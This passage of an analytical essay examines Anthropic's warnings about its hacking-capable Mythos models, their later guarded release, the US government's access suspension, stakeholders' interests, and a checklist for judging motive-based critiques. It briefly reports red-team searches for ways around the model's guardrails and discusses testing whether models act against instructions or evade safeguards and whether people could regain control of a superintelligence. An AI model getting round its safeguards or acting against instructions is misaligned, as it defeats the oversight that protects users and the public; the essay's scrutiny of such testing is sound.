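Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Newport told PBS that the company had changed its mind after six weeks and "minor standard guardrails". The interval was nine weeks, and the guardrails blocked the ability that Anthropic had warned about, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes clear. Anthropic reported that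 outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the guardrails, but that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. But it had said in April that it wanted to release such a model, so the release is weak evidence about whether it had believed its warning.

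Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic then disabled both for all customers. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Newport speculates that officials may have felt duped when Anthropic sold something it had described as so dangerous. If the warning was marketing, it may have helped take the product off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive, because it may not have foreseen the suspension.

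### What the other methods add

Under the symmetry principle, the analyst has to ask about everyone's interests. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. It sells protection against hackers, so it gains if customers are worried. AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find flaws, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. It gains if people think they don't need Mythos Preview. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, a developer with no comparable stake, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

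A sociologist of expectations would examine what the announcement obliged people to do. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and had to develop safeguards before it could sell similar models. Its partners had to search their software for flaws and fix the ones they found.

Those repairs also matter for performativity, because if organisations made them in response to Anthropic's warning, the warning may have helped prevent attacks. Some sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, but nobody knows what would have happened without them.

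The June order resembles the exceptional measures in securitization theory more closely than September's voluntary accord does. Greenberg Traurig calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But officials cited national security, not the survival of humanity, and they acted after Anthropic had put the model on sale, not when it issued the warning.

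Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and so influenced who could speak about it as an expert. Khlaaf was right that most specialists couldn't check the claims, but publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. The charge that such warnings distract from present harms fits this case poorly, because hacking is a present harm.

### From hacking to extinction

Critics who looked at Anthropic's interests had good reason to distrust its account and its partners' praise, and to ask for independent tests. But testers had to run the model to learn that it was much better at exploiting flaws and perhaps only slightly better at finding them, which nobody could have worked out from the company's finances. Once the institute published its results, readers no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone, so the company's motives mattered less.

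This doesn't carry over to extinction warnings. The institute could give Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack, reset the network after each and compare it with older models. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. Outsiders can test parts of Joseph Carlsmith's argument, such as how well models plan, whether they act against instructions and whether safeguards stop them, but they can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist or observe whether people would regain control of it in time. Even for hacking, the institute didn't know how its results would transfer to well-defended networks, and predicting human extinction from tests of present models requires a far larger inference.

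Anthropic's claim about hacking was fairly accurate, but this is only slight evidence that its forecasts of greater dangers are right, because it based the claim on measurements and has to extrapolate to make the forecasts.

### A checklist

A reader can put these questions to any analysis of who benefits from an AI warning:

1. What exactly did the speaker claim, in their own words and on what date?
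2. Is the analyst's conclusion about truth, motive or effect, and is the evidence about the same thing?
3. Who gained, how much, and could they have expected it when they spoke?
4. What conduct would have counted against the analyst's explanation? If the speaker had done the opposite, would the analyst have called that self-interest too?
5. Does the analyst ask the same questions about people who dismiss the warning?
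6. Which parts of the warning can outsiders test, who has tested them, and on which version of the system?
7. If you cross out every sentence about motives, what reason is left for thinking the warning false?
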